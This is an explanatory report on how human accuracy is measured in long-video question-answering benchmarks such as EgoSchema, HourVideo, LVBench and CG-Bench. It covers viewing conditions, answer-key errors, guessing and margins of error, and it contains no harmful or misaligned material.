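# Human accuracy and viewing conditions in long-video question-answering benchmarks

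## What does a human score on a long-video benchmark measure?

A long-video question-answering benchmark is a set of videos, from about three minutes to two hours long, with questions about what happens in them. Researchers use these benchmarks to test AI models that take video as input. Often they also have people answer some of the same questions, and publish those people's accuracy as the human baseline. This baseline usually appears as a single number in a table of model scores.

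*Perception Test 2024* (Heyward, Carreira and colleagues, 2024) presents 1h-walk VQA, a set of 70 questions about ten walking tours of cities, each lasting an hour or more. One question asks how many times the person holding the camera walks past an H&M. A participant watches the tour, keeps count and picks one of five options. The question earns a point if that choice matches the answer key, which lists the options the researchers marked as correct beforehand. The score is the percentage of questions that earn a point, and models are scored the same way.

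Participants score a point when their answer matches the answer key, even if the key is wrong. Suppose a video shows someone walking past a shop four times, but the annotator missed one pass and marked "three" as correct. A participant who counts four gets nothing, while one who makes the annotator's mistake gets the point. A human score therefore measures how often people agree with the key, which is the same as how often they are right only where the key is right. A question has a label error if its marked answer is wrong or another option is equally right, and enough of these errors will keep even a flawless viewer below 100%. Mangalam, Akshulakov and Malik (2023) put the questions in *EgoSchema*, a benchmark of three-minute first-person clips, through two rounds of human checking and still expected some mislabelled ones to remain.

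Guessing also adds to the score. Chance accuracy, the score to expect from random guessing, is 20% with five options and 25% with four. Someone who knows 80 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest among five options will score 84 on average. Guessing can also beat chance when the wording lets people rule out options. *CG-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example question about what a couple did at a dinner in Italy after a man finished singing. One option is driving to the Louvre in Paris, which people can rule out without watching the video.

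Benchmark builders try to remove questions that people or models can answer from the wording alone. Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024) built *HourVideo* from first-person recordings of daily life. They gave their machine-written questions to two language models that could not see the video, and dropped every question that either model got right. On the finished benchmark, GPT-4 scored 19.6% without the video, which is chance. But GPT-4 was one of the two models used for filtering, so this result is weak evidence about how well a person could do from the wording alone.

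### Viewing conditions

Two groups of people can answer the same questions about the same video under viewing conditions so different that they are effectively taking different tests. The viewing conditions of a human baseline are what people could see, hear and replay, whether they read the question first, and how long they had.

The most basic viewing condition is how much of the footage participants see. They may get the whole video or only the passage that contains the answer, and Chen and colleagues tested people both ways. Participants may also get fewer frames. Mangalam and colleagues included a test at one frame per second, or 180 frames for a three-minute clip. Chen and colleagues gave volunteers 128 still frames spread evenly over each video, or roughly one every 13 seconds for their average video length of 27 minutes. Tests like these exist because many models receive only a sample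 of frames, while a person watching at full speed sees much that these models do not.

Participants can hardly answer some questions with the sound off. One item in 1h-walk VQA, for example, asks how many times a bell rings and what time of day it is. *LVBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of YouTube videos averaging 68 minutes, leaves out audio and uses videos chosen to make sense without it. Subtitles matter because they turn speech into text, which a person can skim much faster than they can listen to an hour of talk.

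A human score also depends on how participants can use the player. Those free to pause, skip and replay can read the question, look for the relevant moment and study it, while those who must watch before reading the question rely on memory. Mangalam and colleagues compared these two arrangements and also tested time limits of one minute and three minutes. A one-minute limit on a three-minute clip forces the viewer to skip or speed up.

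The number of questions per video may also affect human scores. HourVideo has an average of 26 per video, and LVBench has about 24 per hour of footage. A participant who has just searched a recording to answer one question already knows much of what they need to answer the next. The wording of one question may also reveal the answer to another. Chandrasegaran and colleagues tested for this leakage in Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 38.9% when it received related questions in batches and 36.8% when it received each question alone. The effect on people could be larger or smaller, since they remember footage from earlier questions, while the model starts afresh on each batch.

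Without these details a human score is hard to interpret, and guides to good benchmarking recommend reporting them. *BetterBench* (2024), a scoring scheme for the quality of AI benchmarks, gives 15 points to a benchmark that states human performance and explains how its makers measured it, and 10 to one that only states it. LVBench would get 10, because its paper reports a human score of 94.4% but does not describe the viewing conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, says that a report should state any differences between the test the people took and the test the model took. This rule would suit video benchmarks just as well.

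### How much of the video the answer needs

The length of a video is a poor guide to how much of it a question depends on. Mangalam and colleagues introduced the temporal certificate to measure how much is needed. It is the smallest set of subclips that is necessary and sufficient to convince a person that the marked answer is right. The certificate's length is the sum of the lengths of its subclips. By convention, the minimum length is a tenth of a second, and two subclips less than five seconds apart count as one.

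The person checking also knows the dataset's rules. Mangalam and colleagues give the example of a ten-second clip of someone skiing, in a dataset where every clip belongs to exactly one of 400 action classes. A viewer who knows that rule needs only a fraction of a second to confirm that the clip shows skiing, while one who doesn't has to watch all ten seconds to make sure that none of the other 399 actions takes place.

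Three questions from 1h-walk VQA show how far certificates can differ within hour-long videos:

- One asks at what value a traffic-light counter began counting down at a crossing near a McDonald's, around the 47-minute mark. A few seconds of footage should settle it, and the question says where they are.
- Another asks how many flags hang on the fence in front of a certain government building. Again a few seconds should be enough, but the participant has to find the fence somewhere in the hour.
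- The H&M question is different in kind. Another pass could come at any point, so unless the count has already reached the highest option on offer, only the rest of the video can rule one out. The strict certificate is close to the whole tour.

The flags question is the important case for interpreting human scores. Its certificate is short because the definition deliberately excludes searching and counts only the evidence once it has been found. Chandrasegaran and colleagues likewise warn benchmark designers that a question a brief segment can answer reduces to finding the moment and then understanding a short clip. People who score well on such questions while controlling the video player have shown that they can search an hour of video and look carefully at a few seconds of it, but not that they can follow an hour-long chain of events.

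LVBench measures clue duration, the minimum video segment needed to answer a question. This is similar to the temporal certificate, except that the certificate concerns confirming an answer someone has already marked. Wang and colleagues group their results into clue durations of up to 10 seconds, 10 to 60 seconds, and more than a minute. In CG-Bench, annotators marked the relevant passages directly. These average 19 seconds each, and most questions have only one, so the evidence for a typical question is between 1% and 2% of its video. The true minimum may be lower, because annotators could draw one interval around several shorter moments.

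Trimming the videos can even remove the search altogether. *LVBench — Temporal Grounding (trimmed)*, shared by shuzhig on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, contains 219 LVBench questions, with each video cut to the stretch that the annotators marked. One question is about what happens between 1:58 and 2:46, and its clip lasts 48 seconds, while the source videos run from 30 to 110 minutes. The question and the answer key are the same in both versions, but a human score on the trimmed clips would be a score on a much easier task.

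### What people use the figure for

A human baseline serves as a reference level for models, a check on the answer key, and a rough guide to how reliably people can check claims about video.

The EgoSchema, HourVideo and LVBench papers all use the human score mainly as a reference level. A model's score of 60% means little alone, but it is more informative beside a human score, provided that the people and the model took the same test.

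Chen and colleagues say that they include human results partly to show agreement with their annotations, which is the second use. If people who did not help write the questions choose the marked option nine times out of ten, few of the marked answers can be wrong, unless the participants share the annotators' mistakes. Low agreement is harder to interpret, because difficult questions, careless participants and errors in the key all lower the percentage. One percentage cannot establish both human ability and the accuracy of the key, because measuring ability assumes that the key is right and testing the key assumes that the participants are. Someone has to check the footage for the questions where the participants and the key disagree.

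A human score on a long-video benchmark is only indirect evidence of how well people can check claims about a video. Someone checking a written account of a recording might have to decide whether the walker really entered two churches in the first half hour. They have no list of alternatives and no assurance that one of them is correct. The account may be partly right, or the footage may not settle the matter. Multiple choice removes most of these difficulties. Participants can see from the options what to look for, they can rule some options out, and a blind guess is still right one time in five.

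Benchmark designers chose multiple choice because it is easier to score. Chandrasegaran and colleagues grant that open-ended questions are closer to how people interact, but they use multiple choice because free text is still difficult to grade automatically. On CG-Bench, people scored 90.3% when choosing among options and 83.7% when answering in their own words. Some of that drop may come from the grading. Chen and colleagues show a case where the answer key has "girl in black clothes" and the answer given was "girl with blonde hair", though both describe the same girl. Writing a free answer is also a different task from judging someone else's statement, so even the 83.7% does not measure how well people check claims.

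### The margin of error

Human baselines often rest on a few hundred questions or fewer, and a different few hundred would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible ones. For a score p on n questions, each simply right or wrong, the 95% margin is then

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

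on either side of the score. The formula works badly near the top of the scale, where a perfect score would have a margin of zero. It also covers only the choice of questions. If three people took the test, a different three might have done better or worse, and the margin takes no account of that. Nor does it help to have ten people answer each question and count ten times as many questions. Miller makes this point about repeated answers from a model: several answers to one question are not independent draws, and pooling them as if they were gives the wrong error.

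Questions about the same video are not independent either. If a recording is dark or confusing, or the participant was tired that afternoon, all the answers about it suffer together. Statisticians who run trials on whole groups, such as school classes, have a standard correction for this. With m questions per video and a correlation ρ between answers on the same video, the variance grows by the factor

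1 + (m − 1)ρ

and the margin grows by the square root of that factor, as *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* sets out. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values of ρ in practice between 0 and 0.20, with a wide range beyond. Those values come from groups of people, and answers about one video need not behave the same way. But even a modest ρ matters when m is large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, Miller found that allowing for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

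Suppose people answer 200 questions on an invented benchmark and match the key on 160, a score of 80%. The simple formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 5.5 points, so the interval runs from 74.5% to 85.5%. If the questions come from only ten videos, 20 to each, and ρ is 0.10, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.10 = 2.9. The margin grows by √2.9, or about 1.7, to 9.4 points. The interval then runs from 70.6% to 89.4%, as wide as if people had answered only 69 unrelated questions. With ρ at 0.20, the margin would be just over 12 points. The multiplier of 1.96 is also slightly too small for a sample of only ten videos.

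A model that scored 73% on these questions would fall outside the first interval and inside the second. Comparing scores question by question tests the gap better than either interval. When two models have answered the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference on each question and computing the error of those differences. Much of the variation cancels because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. This method also works for a model and a group of people if the researchers publish the human answers to each question.

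## How does accuracy change with the way people watch?

A few studies kept the benchmark the same and changed what people saw or how long they had. They are better evidence about viewing conditions than comparisons of human scores across benchmarks, which are of little use because the videos and questions differ too. EgoSchema's study tested five conditions, the most of these studies.

### EgoSchema's five conditions

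EgoSchema has 5,063 five-option questions about three-minute clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video. Language models wrote the questions from timestamped notes on what the camera wearer did. A typical question asks for the "overarching behavior" of the wearer and another man, and the answer is that the man is teaching the wearer a card game. Human curators removed questions about how often something happened and any question with a temporal certificate shorter than 30 seconds.

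Mangalam and colleagues measured the certificates of 100 randomly chosen EgoSchema questions and found a median of about 100 seconds, more than half the clip. They also estimated certificates for other video datasets, spending at least two hours on each. EgoSchema's certificates were 5.7 times as long as those of the next-highest dataset, though the 30-second minimum guaranteed part of that difference.

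Ten employees of Quantigo, a data-labelling company, took the human test. Quantigo staff had also curated the questions, but the ten were a separate team, which makes prior exposure unlikely. Quantigo's teams in Bangladesh earned five dollars an hour. Mangalam and colleagues do not state whether the ten test-takers worked there, how well they read English, how many of them answered each question, or whether the same people took the test under every condition. They do give the rules:

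| Condition | Rules | Video tested | Accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | No time limit, aim for accuracy | 9 hours | 75.0% | ±6.3 |
| Watch first | Unlimited viewing, then the question, with no return to the video | 5 hours | 76.2% | ±8.3 |
| Under three minutes | Limit covers watching, reading and answering | 5 hours | 68.0% | ±9.1 |
| Under one minute | Limit covers watching, reading and answering | 5 hours | 67.0% | ±9.2 |
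| One frame per second | 180 frames, no time limit | 5 hours | 67.2% | ±9.2 |

The margins come from the simple formula for a score on n questions, with 100 questions for five hours of video and 180 for nine. These counts are guesses based on Mangalam and colleagues' treatment of five hours as 100 questions when they measure certificates, since they give no count for the human test. Scores of 67.0%, 68.0% and 75.0% fit the guessed counts (67/100, 68/100 and 135/180), but 67.2% and 76.2% do not fit 100 questions answered once each.

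Several people answering each question would explain the decimals. For instance, if all ten had answered all 100 questions, 762 matches out of 1,000 would make 76.2%. The margin of error would then be narrower than 8.3 points, but still wider than the 2.6 points that 1,000 unrelated questions would give.

### Time pressure and frame rate

The one-minute limit left little time to watch the video. One of EgoSchema's published examples is about 100 words long, including its five answer options. At four words a second, reading it takes 25 seconds, which leaves 35 seconds to watch about a fifth of the clip at normal speed. Even the three-minute limit was too short to read the text and then watch the whole clip at normal speed. Anyone who didn't have an answer in time had to guess.

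The hurried viewers still matched the key 67.0% of the time. If they guessed evenly among the five options whenever they did not know, they knew about 59% of the answers. Test-takers can choose the right answer without seeing enough to be convinced of it, because they only have to find it more plausible than the other four. This may help explain the surprisingly high score on questions whose median certificate, the footage needed to convince someone that an answer is right, is 100 seconds. In the 100-word example, a man plays the guitar and wanders around an apartment, and the marked answer describes the mood as casual and relaxed. A few glimpses of him would make the options about conflict or an urgent problem much less plausible.

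The wording of the answers may also have helped. In some of their prompts, Mangalam and colleagues asked the language models to make the wrong answers "significantly longer" than the right ones. The models did not always do this, but a test-taker who noticed that correct answers tended to be shorter could have used the pattern, especially without time to watch the video. A separate filter removed questions that a language model could guess from the text, but nobody tested people on the questions without the video, so there is no way to tell how much of the 67.0% came from watching.

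People with no constraint scored 8 points higher than people with one minute. If the two samples are independent, their variances add, and the margin on the difference is

1.96 × √( 0.750 × 0.250 / 180 + 0.670 × 0.330 / 100 ) ≈ 0.112

or about 11 points. So the data fit anything from a 19-point loss under time pressure to a 3-point gain. A gain would be odd, since it is hard to see how a one-minute limit could help, but the size of the loss is wide open. The same goes for frame rate. People who saw one frame per second scored 7.8 points below the unconstrained group, again with a margin of about 11.

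The evidence for a real effect is stronger when the conditions are pooled. All three restricted groups scored 67% or 68%, and both unrestricted groups scored 75% or 76%. If the pooled results are treated as coming from 300 and 280 separate questions, they differ by 8.0 points with a margin of error of 7.3, which just excludes zero. This calculation is generous because the conditions were grouped after the results were known, and because it assumes that no question appears twice. Even if the result holds, it suggests only that restrictions lower accuracy on average, and doesn't show whether the time limit or the missing frames caused the drop.

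If the conditions shared clips, comparing them question by question might be more precise. Suppose that on 100 shared questions the hurried group missed 12 that the unhurried group got right, and got 4 right that the unhurried group missed. The 8-point gap would have a margin of error of 7.7 points. If those counts were 20 and 12, the gap would be the same but the margin would be 11 points. If the same people also took both conditions, anyone who had already rushed through a clip would have an advantage when they saw it again without a time limit. Mangalam and colleagues don't report whether the conditions shared clips or in what order people took them.

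The paper notes that people gained little from having three minutes instead of one, just one point. The margin of error on that difference is 13 points, so the two extra minutes could have helped a lot or not at all.

### Watching before reading the question

The watch-first group had the highest score, 76.2% against 75.0% with no constraint. The 1.2-point difference has a margin of error of 10.5 points, so watching first could be about 9 points worse or nearly 12 points better. Mangalam and colleagues suggest that people who have not seen the text can concentrate on the video, while the others divide their attention, but these scores do not establish that watching first has any effect.

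Another weakness of the explanation is that people in the unconstrained group were also free to watch the clip before reading anything, and then go back to it. If watching first is the better strategy, they may not have realised it, or they may have skimmed the video because the question was already in front of them. A rule that makes people watch first could discourage skimming, which would raise scores without changing how well people divide their attention.

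Remembering the video should also be fairly easy in EgoSchema, because the clips last three minutes and the questions are mostly about their general course. The watch-first group could replay a clip as often as they liked before moving on, so their results do not measure memory of a single viewing. Questions about an hour-long walking tour can be much harder to answer from memory, because hardly anyone would count how often the walker passed an H&M unless told to beforehand. The near-tie on EgoSchema therefore does not show that question order is unimportant for longer videos.

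### When most of the frames are missing

On CG-Bench, volunteers who saw only 128 stills from each video scored 59.85%, while people with the full video scored 90.3%. Chen and colleagues ran the stills test on 30 videos with 296 questions, and used 128 stills whether the video lasted ten minutes or eighty. That is far less than one frame per second, a rate at which people still see a clip as a jerky film.

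The drop from 90.3% with the full video to 59.85% with the stills is much too large to be due to chance. The margin of error on 59.85% is 5.6 points if answers are independent, or 7.7 if answers about the same video have a correlation of 0.10. Chen and colleagues do not report how many questions the 90.3% is based on, but even with only 50, the 30-point gap would be well outside the margin of error. Correct guesses also make the drop look smaller. CG-Bench questions have about seven options on average, so chance accuracy is around 14%. If people guessed at random when they did not know the answer, they knew about 89% of the answers with the full video and 53% with the stills.

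The spacing of the frames accounts for much of this. With stills 13 seconds apart in a video of average length, a typical 19-second marked passage gets one or two frames, and a brief event can fall between them. On EgoSchema, one frame per second gives about 100 frames of a median certificate. The number of frames that show the evidence probably matters more than the frame rate, though this compares two benchmarks with different questions. Mangalam and colleagues also assert, without reporting a test, that people could not answer their example questions from nine frames per clip. For a median question, about five of those frames would show the evidence.

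Two features of the CG-Bench study make the loss look larger than it might be elsewhere:

- Chen and colleagues had removed questions that small models could answer from a sparse set of frames. The questions that remained were hard to answer from stills by design.
- Still frames have no sound. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, scored 16.8% from the questions alone and 34.3% when it had a video's subtitles but no images, the latter on a sample of questions about subtitled videos. Speech evidently carries some of the answers. If the full-video group could hear it, part of their advantage came from listening, but the paper does not state whether they could.

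The gap between people and models depends heavily on how people watch. GPT-4o, given 128 frames per video, scored 45.2% on the whole benchmark, 45 points below people given the full video and 15 points below people given the same number of frames. Most of the larger gap therefore reflects information the model did not receive, although the people given frames answered only a sample of the questions.

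### When people see only the relevant passage

On CG-Bench, people who got only the marked passage scored 92.2%, just 1.9 points more than people with the whole video.

Having to search a 27-minute video seems to have lowered people's accuracy very little. It is hard to be more exact because Chen and colleagues give neither the sample size nor the viewing rules for these two scores. If each score came from 296 questions, as in the frames test, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.5 points. If the same people took both versions, they would already have known the questions the second time, which could have affected the comparison. And if people had no time limit, accuracy is a poor measure of how hard the search was, because a long search takes more time but may still end in the right answer.

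Even when people were given a clip containing the evidence, their answers differed from the answer key on nearly 8% of questions, so having to search for the evidence cannot explain those disagreements.

Chen and colleagues also had people mark the passage that supported their answer. These passages matched the annotators' only loosely. On average, the time that both passages covered was 35.5% of the time that at least one covered. People chose the right option and marked a passage with enough overlap on 29.8% of questions, averaged over five overlap thresholds from 10% to 50%.

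Small differences in where people place the ends of a passage have a large effect on this measure, so the result may be less poor than it looks beside 90.3%. Two 20-second passages that start ten seconds apart share only ten of the thirty seconds they cover together, or 33%. People may have found the right moment but marked different start and end points, or they may have found other evidence for the same answer elsewhere in the video. The second possibility matters for any test on trimmed clips, because the annotators' passage may be enough to answer the question without being the only passage that is.

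### Films without pictures, words or either

Feature films tell their stories through both images and dialogue, so they are useful for testing how much people rely on each. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MoVQA*, collected 21,953 five-option questions about 100 films. (They later retitled the paper LvBench, which is different from LVBench, with a capital V, the benchmark of YouTube videos.) They tested people with the question alone, with subtitles, with video, and with both subtitles and video. The paper does not state how many people took part, how many questions they answered or whether they could pause and replay.

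People who saw only the question and its options scored about 40%, twice the chance accuracy of 20%. The benefit of watching the film is therefore better measured from 40% than from chance. If people scored 80% with the whole film, they would be 60 points above chance, but only 40 of those points would come from watching it.

Some of the 40% probably comes from the wording. A model called FrozenBiLM scored 22.4% on the shorter-scene questions when it had only the text. After training on other questions from the benchmark, it scored 36.0%, still without seeing any film, so the options must contain patterns unrelated to the film in question. Zhang and colleagues had already rejected options written by ChatGPT for a similar reason. Those wrong answers were often conspicuously longer or shorter than the right one, and FrozenBiLM could be trained to score about 79% on them. With options that people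 had corrected, it scored 41.5% on the shorter scenes after the same training.

Many people will also have seen the films, which include *Titanic*, *The Godfather* and *The Shawshank Redemption*, and a question that names a character can identify the film. In *Short Film Dataset (SFD)* (2024) and a 2026 extension, Ghermi, Wang and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps a language model. GPT-4 correctly answered 71.3% of questions in MovieQA, an older film benchmark, from the film's title and the question. Its accuracy fell to 53.9% without the title, and to 31.4% when the characters' names were also removed. On a set of little-known amateur films, it scored between 16% and 18% in all three cases. People forget more than GPT-4 does, but they too can answer a question about *Titanic* without watching it again. One of MoVQA's six question types asks for outside knowledge, such as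 facts about the actors or the cultural background.

Scores on another type of question can depend heavily on viewing rules that go unreported. Just under a third of MoVQA's questions ask when something happens, and the options are five equal stretches of time, given to the second. Participants who can see a clock and control the player can jump to each stretch and check. Those who watch straight through would have to remember, for example, that a scene began nearly 37 minutes in, so they could score very differently even if they understood the film equally well.

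Human accuracy on MoVQA fell as questions drew on more scenes. The benchmark asks about the same films at three lengths: single scenes averaging 7.8 minutes, groups of scenes averaging 22 minutes, and whole films averaging just over two hours. Judging by the question counts in the 2023 version, the mix of question types was nearly the same at each length, except that outside-knowledge questions appeared only for single scenes, so the mix is unlikely to be the main reason for the fall.

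It is harder to tell whether accuracy fell because people had more footage to search or more evidence to put together, since both increase from single scenes to whole films. Zhang and colleagues measured certificates for 200 questions and found median lengths of about 200 seconds for single scenes, 320 for groups of scenes and 540 for whole films. The evidence therefore grows less than threefold from single scenes to whole films, while the footage grows sixteenfold. Showing people only the relevant passages for the whole-film questions, as in the CG-Bench test, would help separate the two effects.

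Ghermi and colleagues ran a more carefully described test on short films, which average about 13 minutes. Some participants got the full film, some a version with neither sound nor subtitles, and some only the subtitles as text. Each participant was in only one group, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from a fuller version. Participants were assigned films at random, and the test software showed them the title but no plot summary.

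People and language models performed about equally when both had only the transcript, but models did much worse than people with pictures alone. The human lead on these films therefore came from what people could see.

The 2026 paper describes all three groups but gives a human score only for the full film. Ten participants answered about 460 questions, 47.3% of a new test set, in their own words, and a language model judged 91.7% of their answers correct. Ghermi and colleagues attribute the rest to human mistakes, questions with subjective answers and errors by the grading model. It remains unknown how much accuracy people lose on the new test when the film is muted or they have only the subtitles.

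## How accurate are people on videos about an hour long, and how long does it take them?

Published human accuracy on videos about an hour long ranges from 85.0% on HourVideo to 99.64% on 1h-walk VQA, a benchmark of city walking tours, with LVBench at 94.4%. Only the 1h-walk VQA study reports how long people took, about eight and a half minutes per question.

### Near-perfect scores on walking tours

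Heyward and colleagues had ten people answer each of their 70 questions. Each participant received 27 questions, so there were about 26 participants. They took 3 hours 50 minutes on average to answer all 27, or about 8.5 minutes per question. Heyward and colleagues call this a zero-shot baseline, a term from model testing that means taking a test without training for it.

A score of 99.64% on 700 answers would mean about two and a half wrong answers, so it cannot be the simple percentage correct out of all 700. Some answers may be missing (two errors in 560 would give 99.64%), or the figure may be an average of averages. Either way, people made only a few errors.

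The ten tours last at least an hour each, so there are at least 600 minutes of footage for 70 questions, or 8.6 minutes per question, which is almost exactly how long people took. If each batch of 27 questions covered all the questions on about four tours, participants had slightly less time than they needed to watch those tours once at normal speed, even without reading the questions. Batches from the tours with the most questions would have left somewhat more time. If the batches mixed questions from all ten tours, each participant had at least ten hours of footage to deal with in under four hours. Many participants therefore probably skipped parts of the videos or sped them up, but Heyward and colleagues describe neither the batches nor the video player.

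People can skip through the video without losing accuracy when a question gives timestamps, such as whether the walker crosses the same bridge around 7:00 and 27:00, but counting questions can require watching the whole tour. The average of 8.5 minutes therefore covers some questions that take a minute or two and others that would take most of an hour if answered separately. Someone working through a batch can answer several questions in one pass through a tour.

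People wrote the questions in two rounds. In the first, each rater watched a whole tour and proposed six questions: two that needed one segment of the video, two that needed two separate segments, one that needed more than two, and one that needed sound as well as pictures. The researchers reviewed the proposals and kept those that nobody could answer from a single frame or a very short clip. In the second round, raters marked every stretch of video where a given event happened, such as the walker crossing a bridge or a clock tower coming into view, and the researchers built questions from the timestamps. Counts based on timestamps are easy to check, so the answer key should contain few mistakes.

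The human score supports this. If one of the 70 marked answers were wrong and all ten participants answered that question correctly, the score could not exceed 98.6%. Heyward and colleagues do not mention correcting or dropping questions after the test. If they made such changes, some of the agreement between the participants and the marked answers would come from them.

Seventy questions are still a small sample. People made so few errors in total that no question can have been answered wrongly by most of those who tried it. But if 4% of all the questions this method could produce were ones most people would get wrong, a sample of 70 would still have about a 6% chance (0.96⁷⁰) of including none of them. On a much larger set of the same kind, people might score closer to 96% than to 99.6%.

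### Three experts on HourVideo

Chandrasegaran and colleagues tested people on a small part of HourVideo, citing the high cost of human evaluation. Three experts answered 213 of the benchmark's 12,976 questions, on 14 of its 500 videos. The 14 videos last 11.2 hours in total and show everyday activities such as cooking, gardening and building work. No expert answered questions about a video they had helped annotate. The experts chose the answer marked correct 85.0% of the time.

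If answers about the same video have a correlation of 0.05, the margin of error is 6.3 points, which gives an interval from 79% to 91%. With about 15 questions per video, this correlation raises the margin from the 4.8 points it would be if the 213 questions were unrelated. The interval should be slightly wider still because there are only 14 videos.

This margin assumes that the experts were given a random sample, which is unclear. HourVideo averages 26 questions per video, so 14 typical videos would have about 364. Either these 14 videos had unusually few questions or the experts answered only some of them. Chandrasegaran and colleagues do not say which is true or how they chose the videos.

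The experts' scores on the four groups of tasks do not fit the overall score:

| Task | Example | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | How did the wearer's activities in the apartment differ from those in the restaurant? | 83.3% |
| Perception | What dairy products did the wearer pick up in the supermarket? | 82.3% |
| Visual reasoning | Did the wearer spend more time cooking or playing the piano? | 83.3% |
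| Navigation | How did the wearer get from the building entrance to the apartment? | 86.7% |

The plain average of these scores is 83.9%. Only navigation is above 85.0%, so it would need a lot of weight to pull the average up that far. Even if the sample contained no perception questions, the share of navigation questions w would have to satisfy

83.3 × (1 − w) + 86.7 × w = 85.0

which makes w one half. Yet navigation questions are rare in HourVideo. They belong to a group of tasks whose questions people wrote by hand, and that whole group makes up only 5.1% of the benchmark. With the benchmark's own mix of questions, these task scores would average at most 83.5%.

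Neither the paper's supplement nor the HourVideo project page gives the weighting behind the 85.0% figure. It may be an average over videos or over experts, in which case a video with five questions counts as much as one with thirty. The discrepancy is only a point or two, well within the margin of error, so it hardly changes the apparent human accuracy.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues do not report important viewing conditions: whether there was a time limit, how long the experts took, whether they could replay the video, whether they had sound, and whether they read the questions first. It is also unclear whether each expert answered all 213 questions. If the three divided the videos between them, each had less than four hours of footage. If all three answered every question, comparing their answers would show where they agreed with each other but disagreed with the answer key.

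The experts could also have answered prediction questions by watching what happened next, if they saw the uncut video. One question template asks what the camera wearer is most likely to do after an activity such as doing the laundry. The benchmark provides timestamps for these questions so that testers can cut the video before the answer appears.

### LVBench's missing test description

Wang and colleagues report a human score for each of LVBench's six categories of video:

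| Category | Human score | Fewest answers that could give it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle | 98.4% | 61 |
| TV shows | 97.2% | 36 |
| Sports | 96.3% | 27 |
| Cartoons | 95.8% | 24 |
| Documentaries | 89.8% | 49 |
| Event records | 87.4% | 87 |
| Overall | 94.4% | 284 |

Wang and colleagues do not report how many questions people answered, so the last column is calculated from the percentages. For example, the smallest number of answers that can give a score of 87.4% is 87, with 76 matches. Adding the minimums for each category gives a total of at least 284 answers, provided that every score is a simple share of answers and was rounded correctly. The true total could be far higher, and it could include several people's answers to the same question.

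The margin of error on 94.4% would be 2.7 points for 284 independent questions and 1.1 points for all 1,549 questions in the benchmark. Accounting for questions that share a video would widen both margins.

The 11-point gap between lifestyle videos and event records is probably not just chance, since its margin of error would be about 8 points even with the smallest possible samples. But these are the highest and lowest of six scores, and comparing the extremes exaggerates a difference. Wang and colleagues do not discuss why people found event records harder. Models had a different pattern. InternVL2-40B, one of the two models they compared with people, did best on documentaries, where people had their second-lowest score.

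Almost everything else about the human test is missing. Wang and colleagues do not state:

- who took part, or how many people did
- whether the participants had written or checked any of the questions
- whether they got the whole video or only the clue segment, the part that contains the answer
- whether they could replay it, and how long they had

The paper's datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, describes professional annotators who earned about $30 per video, but only as the people who produced the questions and answers. Wang and colleagues' project page has a heading for the comparison between models and people but does not describe the test. The conference page for their 2025 version does not link to a supplement.

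Viewing time depends heavily on whether people watched whole videos. LVBench's 103 videos last about 117 hours in total. Watching all of them would mean an average of 4.5 minutes of footage per question, while many clue segments last less than ten seconds. Watching whole videos may affect accuracy much less. On CG-Bench, people who were given only the relevant passage scored just 1.9 points higher than people who were given the whole video.

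### Lower scores on whole films

A fourth study, *Encoding and Controlling Global Semantics for Long-form Video Question Answering* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), has the longest videos and the lowest human score. It introduced two benchmarks with five options per question. People scored 80.29% on Ego-QA, which uses first-person recordings that average 17.5 minutes, and 73.21% on MAD-QA, which uses feature films that average 1.9 hours.

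Ten annotators, from a separate team to the one that had checked the questions, took the test with the answers in random order. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many questions they answered, how much of each film they watched or how long they took. The film score of 73.21% could come from as few as 56 answers, 41 of them correct, which would give a margin of error of about 12 points.

GPT-4 wrote 20 questions for each first-person recording and 60 for each film, using captions of the videos. Ten graduate students then checked that the marked answer was right, that the other four were wrong, and that a person had to watch at least two minutes of video to answer, although the instructions in the appendix set the minimum at 30 seconds. This check and the automatic filters before it removed roughly three-quarters or more of the questions.

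Some of the questions that survived would be hard to settle even by watching carefully. An Ego-QA question asks what someone can infer about a video's "message on leisure and entertainment", but the video was recorded by a camera that somebody wore at home and probably has no message. Two of the answer options are that it celebrates a diversity of activities and that it underscores the need to balance technology with traditional pastimes.

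A MAD-QA question about the film *The Vow* asks what would have happened if a woman had not shared a smile with a man at a government building. In one option, the two would not have started a passionate romance there. In another, they might not have formed a relationship, and he would not have rushed to the hospital after the accident. A viewer who understood the film perfectly could choose either. Another question asks why someone is leaving a pub "at this moment" without specifying the moment.

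The length of the films may not explain the 73.21%, because Nguyen and colleagues do not compare different lengths of the same films, and questions like these would lower scores on a ten-minute video too. Length could still play a part, since people also scored lower on MoVQA when questions drew on more scenes.

Their estimates of how much video people need to watch average 1,204 seconds per question for Ego-QA and 396 seconds for MAD-QA, but the average Ego-QA video lasts only 1,050 seconds. The Ego-QA estimate could exceed the average video length if the longest videos had far more questions than the rest, but an error in one of the figures seems more likely. The estimates are therefore poor evidence about how long such questions take to answer.

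### Why the scores differ

| Benchmark | Average video | Options | Questions people answered | Who wrote the questions | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1h-walk VQA | An hour or more | 5 | 70 | People | 99.64% |
| LVBench | 68 minutes | 4 | Not reported | People | 94.4% |
| HourVideo | 46 minutes | 5 | 213 | Mostly GPT-4 | 85.0% |
| Ego-QA | 17.5 minutes | 5 | Not reported | GPT-4 | 80.29% |
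| MAD-QA | 1.9 hours | 5 | Not reported | GPT-4 | 73.21% |

Video length doesn't explain these differences well. People scored highest on the walking tours, which are the longest videos, and lowest on Ego-QA, whose videos are much shorter than HourVideo's.

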